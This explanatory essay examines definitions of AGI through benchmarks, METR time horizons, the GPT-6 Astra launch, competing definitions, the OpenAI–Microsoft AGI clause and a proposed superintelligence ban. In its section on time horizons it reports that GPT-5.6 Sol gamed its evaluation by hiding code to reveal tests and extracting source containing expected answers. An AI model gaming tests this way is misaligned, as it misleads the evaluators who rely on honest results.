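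The survey is now mainly of historical interest. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, a milestone closer to the task definition. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2047. Although the question was about whole occupations, the answers were close to the older date for tasks. The panel answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof.

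### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer than most benchmarks to testing whether AI can complete a project from the client's request to the finished work. It gives AI agents the same briefs and files that freelancers had used to complete paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

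Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a very large rise in a year, but the model still failed on more than half of the projects. A freelancer had completed each project, so every failure was on work that humans can do. The index also leaves out projects that require working in a team or talking to the client during the work, which make up much of what the consultancy does.

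Other tests on real work have had similar results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the use of coding agents inside the company. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Testing them only on the checks would have greatly overstated their ability.

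### Time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR pays professionals to do each task and records their times. It then runs the model on each task six times, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

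In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person could do in 27 hours. METR rejects this reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* because most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to vary enormously. The human times also come from people who were new to each problem, and an employee who already knew the software might need much less time.

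A half chance of success is also far below what the task definition requires. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, gives METR's figures for GPT-5: a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for GPT-5 imply that b is about 0.8, so we can read off what the curve would give for stricter standards:

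| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes (METR's figure) |
| 80% | 25 minutes (METR's figure) |
| 90% | 9 minutes (from the curve) |
| 99% | half a minute (from the curve) |

We shouldn't take the bottom of the table literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the curve is the wrong shape in this region. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. So it is much easier for a model to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Still, horizons shrink a lot when we require more reliability. METR expects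 them to grow at a similar rate at every level of reliability, which would delay reliable work on long tasks but not prevent it.

Running a model several times and keeping the best attempt helps only on tasks it sometimes gets right. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures were on tasks it couldn't do, and to meet the task definition, a system would have to do all of those that people can do.

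The trend is more robust than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon also depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The model hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and on another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

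Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work. He estimates that, at 80 percent success, the best models should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's own figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam thinks benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, which is very likely part of the explanation. Another part may be that researchers sometimes give agents jobs that a person couldn't have finished either, and those shouldn't count against an AI under the task definition.

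METR has begun to test work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. A system would need this kind of judgement to decide whether its own work was any good, though models are improving at such tasks too.

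### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters on 3 September 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. Four days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

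It wasn't clear how literally Brockman meant this. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, he answered that the term had become more of a spiritual concept, tied to the company's mission, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). At about the same time, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI wasn't quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80 percent of the way there. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

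Brockman's main evidence was Astra's result on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that result as 99.9 percent, achieved with the adapted software, compared with 62.7 percent with the standard software. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes November scores of 100 and 70.3 percent, respectively, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the games test how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence. He offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

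A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI, from Turing's game to Nilsson's employment test. The results were very uneven. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on a test of computer use and 41.4 percent on a test of automating office work. Astra had no results for some of the proposed tests, including Turing's game, for which AGI Society cited results from earlier GPT models.

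The comparison includes ten tasks from a bet between Gary Marcus, a sceptic about current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They bet at odds of 10 to 1 on whether AI would succeed at eight of the ten by the end of 2027. The tasks range from writing short biographies without inventing facts to producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus pointed to them again in his reply to Huang.

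Several readers objected that hardly any human could do the last few tasks, so the bet requires more than AGI. That is fair if AGI means the range of one ordinary person, but some people do win Nobel Prizes, so the tasks belong on the "someone can" list. Another reader noticed that the bet's terms don't include repeatability. An AI that wrote one legal brief without inventing a case might win Brundage a point, but a law firm would need to know whether it could do the same in the next hundred. The task definition also requires all ten tasks, so an AI that did only eight of them would not qualify, however well it did them.

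In April 2026, when people were already calling earlier models AGI, Benjamin Todd considered the most prominent definitions in *Do we already have AGI?* and answered no. He granted that AI was superhuman at some intellectual tasks, but he listed others at which it was worse than almost everyone, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or running a vending machine when customers are trying to cheat it. Some people reply that the models are already intelligent enough and only need the right software around them. Todd thinks that some of the gaps are in the models' basic skills, and that until that software exists, we don't have AGI.

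Some of Todd's examples have dated quickly. He wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation, but by September Astra was filling in tax forms. Running a business still seems difficult, though. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind with the rent, approved whatever leave the staff asked for, and lost $62,000 in the first four months.

Under the task definition, neither Astra nor any later public model was AGI by November 2026. Astra scored about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's table, so it failed nearly four in five of the projects that freelancers had finished. A high score in mathematics can't make up for those failures. Combining models wouldn't have been enough either, because Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21 percent, and even if it, Astra and Fable 5.2 had all succeeded at different projects,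 together they would have completed only about 83 percent. These results don't cover the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released.

The answer is less clear if "what humans can do" means what a single person can do. Hardly anyone can both draw up plans for a house and animate a short film, so an AI that fails at most freelance projects may still have a wider range than any one person. Whether it can do everything an ordinary person can depends more on simpler tasks, like the bathroom task.

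## How the definition compares with its rivals in science, contracts and law

Much of the argument over GPT-6 Astra was about what AGI means. Two people could accept all the same game scores and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. It is more useful to ask what people want a definition for than to try to find the true one.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, distinguishes several uses for a definition of AGI. A definition can be vague and still give researchers a shared vocabulary. Forecasters want one that follows a measurable trend. A definition meant to trigger precautions should be met early, even if this causes some false alarms. Aguilera Briones concentrates on a fourth use, deciding publicly whether a given system is AGI, because contracts, regulations and investments can depend on the answer.

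For that purpose, Aguilera Briones scores definitions as low, partial or high on five questions. The middle column of the table below gives the scores for a typical task-based definition, in which AGI matches or exceeds people at *most* cognitive tasks. The last column shows what changes if we replace "most" with "every" and fill in the details as a defender of the task definition should.

| Question | "Most cognitive tasks" | "Every intellectual task humans can do" |
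|---|---|---|
| Could competent people agree on the result of a test? | Partial | One failure settles the matter, but no finite test can show success |
| Does it require a breadth that nobody can adjust afterwards? | Low | Nobody gets to choose the tasks |
| Is it clear whether the AI must set its own goals? | Low | It needn't, but it must get from request to result without human work |
| Is the standard of comparison precise? | Low | Whatever someone can do, at a professional's error rate |
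| Does the same rule give comparable results over time? | Low | Only if the definition fixes a date, since people keep learning to do new things |

The low scores are largely due to definitions that say "most tasks" without listing them, which lets whoever claims to have built AGI pick the tasks. The AI supplier could test its system on 500 kinds of job, drop the 200 where it did worst, and announce that it beats professionals at most of the rest. Aguilera Briones adds that definitions of this kind have never required a system to face a task its designers didn't anticipate.

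Requiring "every" task resolves both complaints. The requirement covers drainage plans, whether or not the supplier mentions them, and working out unfamiliar tasks, because people do that too. But the supplier still chooses which results to publish, so a strict definition doesn't protect anyone who relies on the supplier's own tests.

Aguilera Briones also acknowledges a pragmatic defence of defining AGI by task performance. If a system does expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding some further kind of generality can seem like metaphysics. Aguilera Briones finds this somewhat persuasive, but sees it as an argument for choosing one definition over another, and thinks people should make it openly and disclose what they stand to gain.

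These scores are the judgement of one person, Aguilera Briones, who chose the definitions, wrote and applied the criteria, and pieced together the "most tasks" wording from several common versions. Aguilera Briones admits that it is unknown whether other people would give the same scores.

### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, proposed a much more abstract definition with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

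Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. An agent that collects the full reward only in the simpler environment adds 0.125 to its score, while an agent that collects it only in the more complex one adds about 0.001.

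This weighting can produce odd results for human work. Suppose every desk job takes at least 1,000 bits to describe. A billion desk jobs together would then count for less than one 900-bit game. Imagine that one AI does all of those jobs but fails at the game, which people can't play either, and another plays the game perfectly but can't do any of the jobs. If they are equally good at everything else, the second AI has the higher universal intelligence, but only the first could meet the task definition.

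Program length also depends on the programming language, so anyone who wanted the engineering consultancy's work to count for more could design a language in which a three-bit program describes it. No method can calculate K for every environment, so testers can only approximate the score.

Legg and Hutter's measure is more useful as theory. It doesn't use humans as the standard, so it avoids the complaint by Goldfeder and colleagues that people call themselves general by definition. It also requires learning, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in. But every agent gets some score, and the formula doesn't include a minimum score for AGI.

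### Levels and profiles of ability

Legg later helped to write a definition that does use humans as the standard. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The "Expert" and "Virtuoso" levels raise the threshold to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper classed ChatGPT as "Emerging".

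Suppose an AI does most kinds of desk work better than half the professionals who do them, but can't draw up a drainage plan. It would probably be a Competent AGI, the level that Aguilera Briones says matches most earlier ideas of AGI. The task definition would exclude it until it could draw up the plan too.

Levels have the advantage of letting us describe progress without arguing about a single threshold. Morris and colleagues also treat autonomy separately, so a system's level stays the same whether a client uses it as a tool or lets it work alone. Aguilera Briones gives the levels high scores for breadth and for clarity about autonomy, but only partial scores on the other questions, partly because Morris and colleagues describe what a good set of tests would be like without supplying one.

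DeepMind's later cognitive framework, from 2026, starts from abilities instead of tasks. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including perception, learning, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and compares an AI's results on each with those of a sample of adults. The resulting profile might show that an AI is better than nearly everyone at reasoning but worse than most at judging its own mistakes.

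*A Definition of AGI*, which sets the standard at a well-educated adult, also uses ten abilities. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which results go together when people take many different mental tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 percent to an "AGI score", and AGI requires 100 percent. In October 2025 the scores were:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
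|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are over a year old, and models have improved a lot since. The differences between abilities are more interesting than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing what it had just learned, which would be extraordinary in a person.

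Equal weights make the total easy to misread. An AI with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90 percent, as would an AI that fell slightly short in all ten. The first would forget its clients from one day to the next, while the second might be nearly ready to replace an office worker.

An AI could meet this definition without meeting the task definition, or the reverse. An AI with all the abilities of a well-educated adult would score 100 percent, but it might not be able to do every task that someone can do. It might be unable to practise law, for example, since most well-educated adults can't. *A Definition of AGI* accepts this, and describes its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

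An AI whose main model can't store memories might still do every intellectual task by keeping excellent notes. It would be AGI under the task definition, but under the ability definition that would depend on whether the testers let it use its notes. They have a reason not to, because they want to measure memory itself rather than a way of working around its absence.

Chollet's warning about chess applies to these tests too, since a good result may be weaker evidence of ability in a machine than in a person. Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for testability but notes that nobody has established that the tests measure the same abilities in AI as in people.

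### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is less demanding than the task definition because it covers only "most" such work, but more demanding because the systems must outperform people, not just equal them.

An AI might do 80 percent of all paid work, measured by value, better than people and without supervision. It would meet the charter's definition even if it couldn't decipher an unknown script, which hardly anyone pays for. But an AI that did every intellectual task might fail the charter's definition if more than half of valuable work required manual labor.

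Which work counts as valuable also changes. Most people in 1800 worked the land, and machines have since taken over most of what they did. The charter wouldn't count those machines as AGI because they weren't highly autonomous, but they show why a list of valuable work needs a fixed date. Otherwise, each kind of work might become cheap once AI could do it, and the most valuable work would always be whatever AI couldn't yet do. Aguilera Briones mentions a forecasting threshold that avoids this problem. AI would meet it by being able to automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the economy of 2025.

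METR's definition falls between the charter's and the task definition. Under it, an AI is AGI if it automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

Some people think an economic definition is the only kind that makes sense. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. In her view, scientists now explain intelligence better by studying separate capabilities, and "general intelligence" refers to nothing real. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, an October 2025 blog post by 4gravitons, largely accepts this about science but treats AGI as an economic term, comparing it with a word processor.

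"Word processing" is also a mixture of jobs rather than a natural kind. Typewriters already did some of those jobs, and writers still do others. But we know what a word processor is, and it transformed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. AGI could similarly be a product that does enough intellectual tasks for people to stop hiring other people to do them.

The comparison helps explain why a collection of programs can count. People still call something a word processor when its spelling checker came from another company. The comparison also shows that the task definition can still hold if Vallor is right, since it refers to tasks and not to a hidden quantity behind them. But a word processor can't learn bookkeeping when the office needs a bookkeeper. An economic idea of AGI that leaves out learning would count the forty million fixed programs as AGI if clients seldom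 asked for anything new.

Aguilera Briones objects that economic value isn't a cognitive property. A supermarket might replace its cashiers with self-service tills because the customers do the work for free. Job losses are therefore poor evidence of machine intelligence, though they may be what a government most wants to predict.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI won't cross any threshold of capability that suddenly transforms the economy. The first atomic bomb was a milestone because everyone could see it had worked. A general-purpose technology transforms the economy more slowly, as firms find uses for it and reorganise their work around it, which can take decades.

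If we define AGI by its effects, we may recognise it only long after someone has built it, but if we define it by what it can do, we won't know from its arrival when the effects will follow.

Definitions of AGI based on its effects also depend on things other than what the AI can do. METR lists one that requires the world economy to grow by 10 percent a year. If governments banned an AI that could do every intellectual task, growth might stay at 3 percent, and the AI wouldn't meet this definition even though the ban hadn't changed its abilities.

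We can avoid this by defining capability separately from diffusion (how widely people use a technology). Doctors, for example, measure how well a vaccine works separately from how many people have had it. *A Definition of AGI* makes the same distinction and says that its score doesn't directly predict automation. Nilsson also made it in 2005, when he asked only whether machines could do the jobs.

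This answers half of the dilemma, but Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that a milestone is of little use to planners if they can't use it to predict what will happen next. Two countries could buy the same AI on the same day, and one might let it approve structural drawings while the other required a human engineer's signature for another thirty years.

For most capabilities this seems right, but "every intellectual task" is a special case. Much of what slows the spread of a technology is intellectual work, such as redesigning procedures, adapting software and persuading a board. An AI that met the task definition could do a lot of this work, unlike electric motors, which couldn't reorganise the factories that bought them. But it couldn't speed up a public inquiry's hearings or build the laboratories its experiments needed. So we should expect it to spread faster than earlier technologies, but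 we can't work out a date from this.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, the definition of AGI had large financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's wording through the companies' public statements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology that came after.

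The charter's definition was too loose for a contract. "Most economically valuable work" leaves open which work counts and who measures it, and OpenAI had an interest in the answer. Aguilera Briones reports that, according to public accounts, OpenAI initially had the power to decide whether AGI had been achieved. It could therefore have freed itself from an obligation by announcing that it had achieved AGI.

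In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, it would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

The financial test is much easier to check than the charter's definition, but it measures earnings rather than ability. A company might earn $100 billion from a system that only wrote advertisements, if it wrote them well enough and had no competitors. If five companies each had an AI that did every intellectual task, competition might push prices so low that none of them could earn that much, and their systems would not qualify as AGI.

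The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until the panel confirmed AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. A panel makes it harder for an interested party to decide its own case, but the experts would still have needed a definition to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition hadn't changed.

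Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of what depended on it. Under the terms of 27 April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the clause no longer had any effect. Brockman supported that reading in September, when he told reporters at Astra's launch that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

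The companies changed the arrangement twice within seven months and ended with fixed dates, which don't require a panel of experts to interpret. Aguilera Briones points out that they never gave their reasons. They may have given up because nobody could define AGI, or they may simply have wanted a different deal. If Brockman had spoken of "the AGI era" a year earlier, his exact meaning would have mattered to Microsoft legally.

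### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate a definition that no longer suited them. People who face prison under a legal definition can't.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence in the United States and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

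People generally use "superintelligence" for something beyond AGI. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump said he would use the word for AI as a whole, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A developer therefore can't learn much from the name of the bill proposing the ban, and what it covers depends on how it defines its target.

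In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define artificial superintelligence in a way that is close to a definition of AGI. They include any AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They also include systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI that only equalled people at every intellectual task would meet the first part of this definition.

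*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text slightly differently, as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. On that wording, an AI that did all desk work exactly as well as people would not meet the first part, though it might if it ran on a faster computer.

The bill would still ban an AI that automates every intellectual task humans can do. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, which such an AI must have because people do AI research. Roll Call mentions deceiving humans and helping to design weapons as other examples,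 and people can do those things too.

Reason objects that the ban would cover AI already in use, since the sponsors' own press release says that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The objection depends on whether automating research means doing some of it or all of it, and the task definition has the same ambiguity. A court might decide that a model which still needs human researchers hasn't automated the process, but a prosecutor could then argue that the model greatly accelerates it.

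It is less clear whether a set of separate systems would be illegal. The first part of the sponsors' definition refers to "an artificial intelligence system". If one supplier sold four thousand programs and an AI coordinator as a single service, a court could reasonably treat them as one system. The phrase would be harder to apply to patchwork AGI, in which agents from many companies hire each other and no company built the whole. Each developer could say that its own agent only did one narrow task, such as extracting figures from company accounts. The part about disempowering humanity uses the plural "AI systems", which might cover a group, though the sponsors may have meant only that each such system is illegal.

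The ban on precursors could apply to the collection because of a single service in it. To meet the task definition, a collection must be able to create services for new tasks, and must do AI research when ordinary training fails. If one service did all that research, it would be illegal on its own, however narrow the others were. If the supplier divided the research among many services, a court would have to decide whether each of them greatly accelerated the research.

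The temporary pause has a simpler gap. Stan reports that it would apply to systems whose training takes at least 10^25 operations. Training four thousand programs with 10^22 operations each would take four times that threshold in total, but each program would fall far below it. Unless the rules added up the training of connected systems, such a collection could avoid the pause.

The bill's breadth makes sense as a precaution, because its sponsors want to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it and would rather ban too much than too little. But the bill is also a criminal law, and Reason notes that its penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who could go to prison needs to know beforehand whether her program has a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which is hard to judge when almost any advance in AI might lead to it.

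Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. That bill would give a court less to interpret if it defined "recursive self-improvement". The September bill uses the term once but doesn't define it.

### The definitions side by side

The table includes Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns, which Aguilera Briones scores as highly as the well-educated-adult standard. Several definitions don't mention collections, so some answers in the fourth column follow from the definitions' wording rather than from anything their proposers said about collections.

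| Definition | What it measures | Testable? | Can a collection qualify? | Is learning required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task definition | Which human intellectual tasks AI can automate | One failure refutes it, but no finite test confirms it | Yes, if AI chooses and connects the parts | Yes, because learning is one of the tasks |
| Universal intelligence | Expected reward across all computable environments | Only approximately, and with no threshold for AGI | Yes, if it acts as one agent | Yes, because the environment is unknown at the start |
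| Chollet's measure | Efficiency at acquiring new skills | Yes, for chosen sets of puzzles | Yes, if it learns as a whole | Yes |
| Levels of AGI | Performance compared with skilled adults, and breadth | Partly, given suitable benchmarks | Probably, because only capabilities count | Yes, learning new skills is among the tasks |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework | Ten abilities compared with a sample of adults | Yes, where good tests exist | Unclear | Yes, as one of the ten abilities |
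| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Yes, though the choice of tests leaves room for dispute | Unclear, because testers may exclude outside help | Yes, including storing new memories |
| OpenAI's charter | Performance at most economically valuable work | Partly | Yes, the charter refers to "systems" | Only as far as the work demands it |
| The reported Microsoft test | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Yes, once the money has come in | Yes | No |
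| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Broad human-level or superhuman ability, power to disempower humanity, or a precursor of these | Partly | Unclear under the main definition, but one part could be illegal as a precursor | No |
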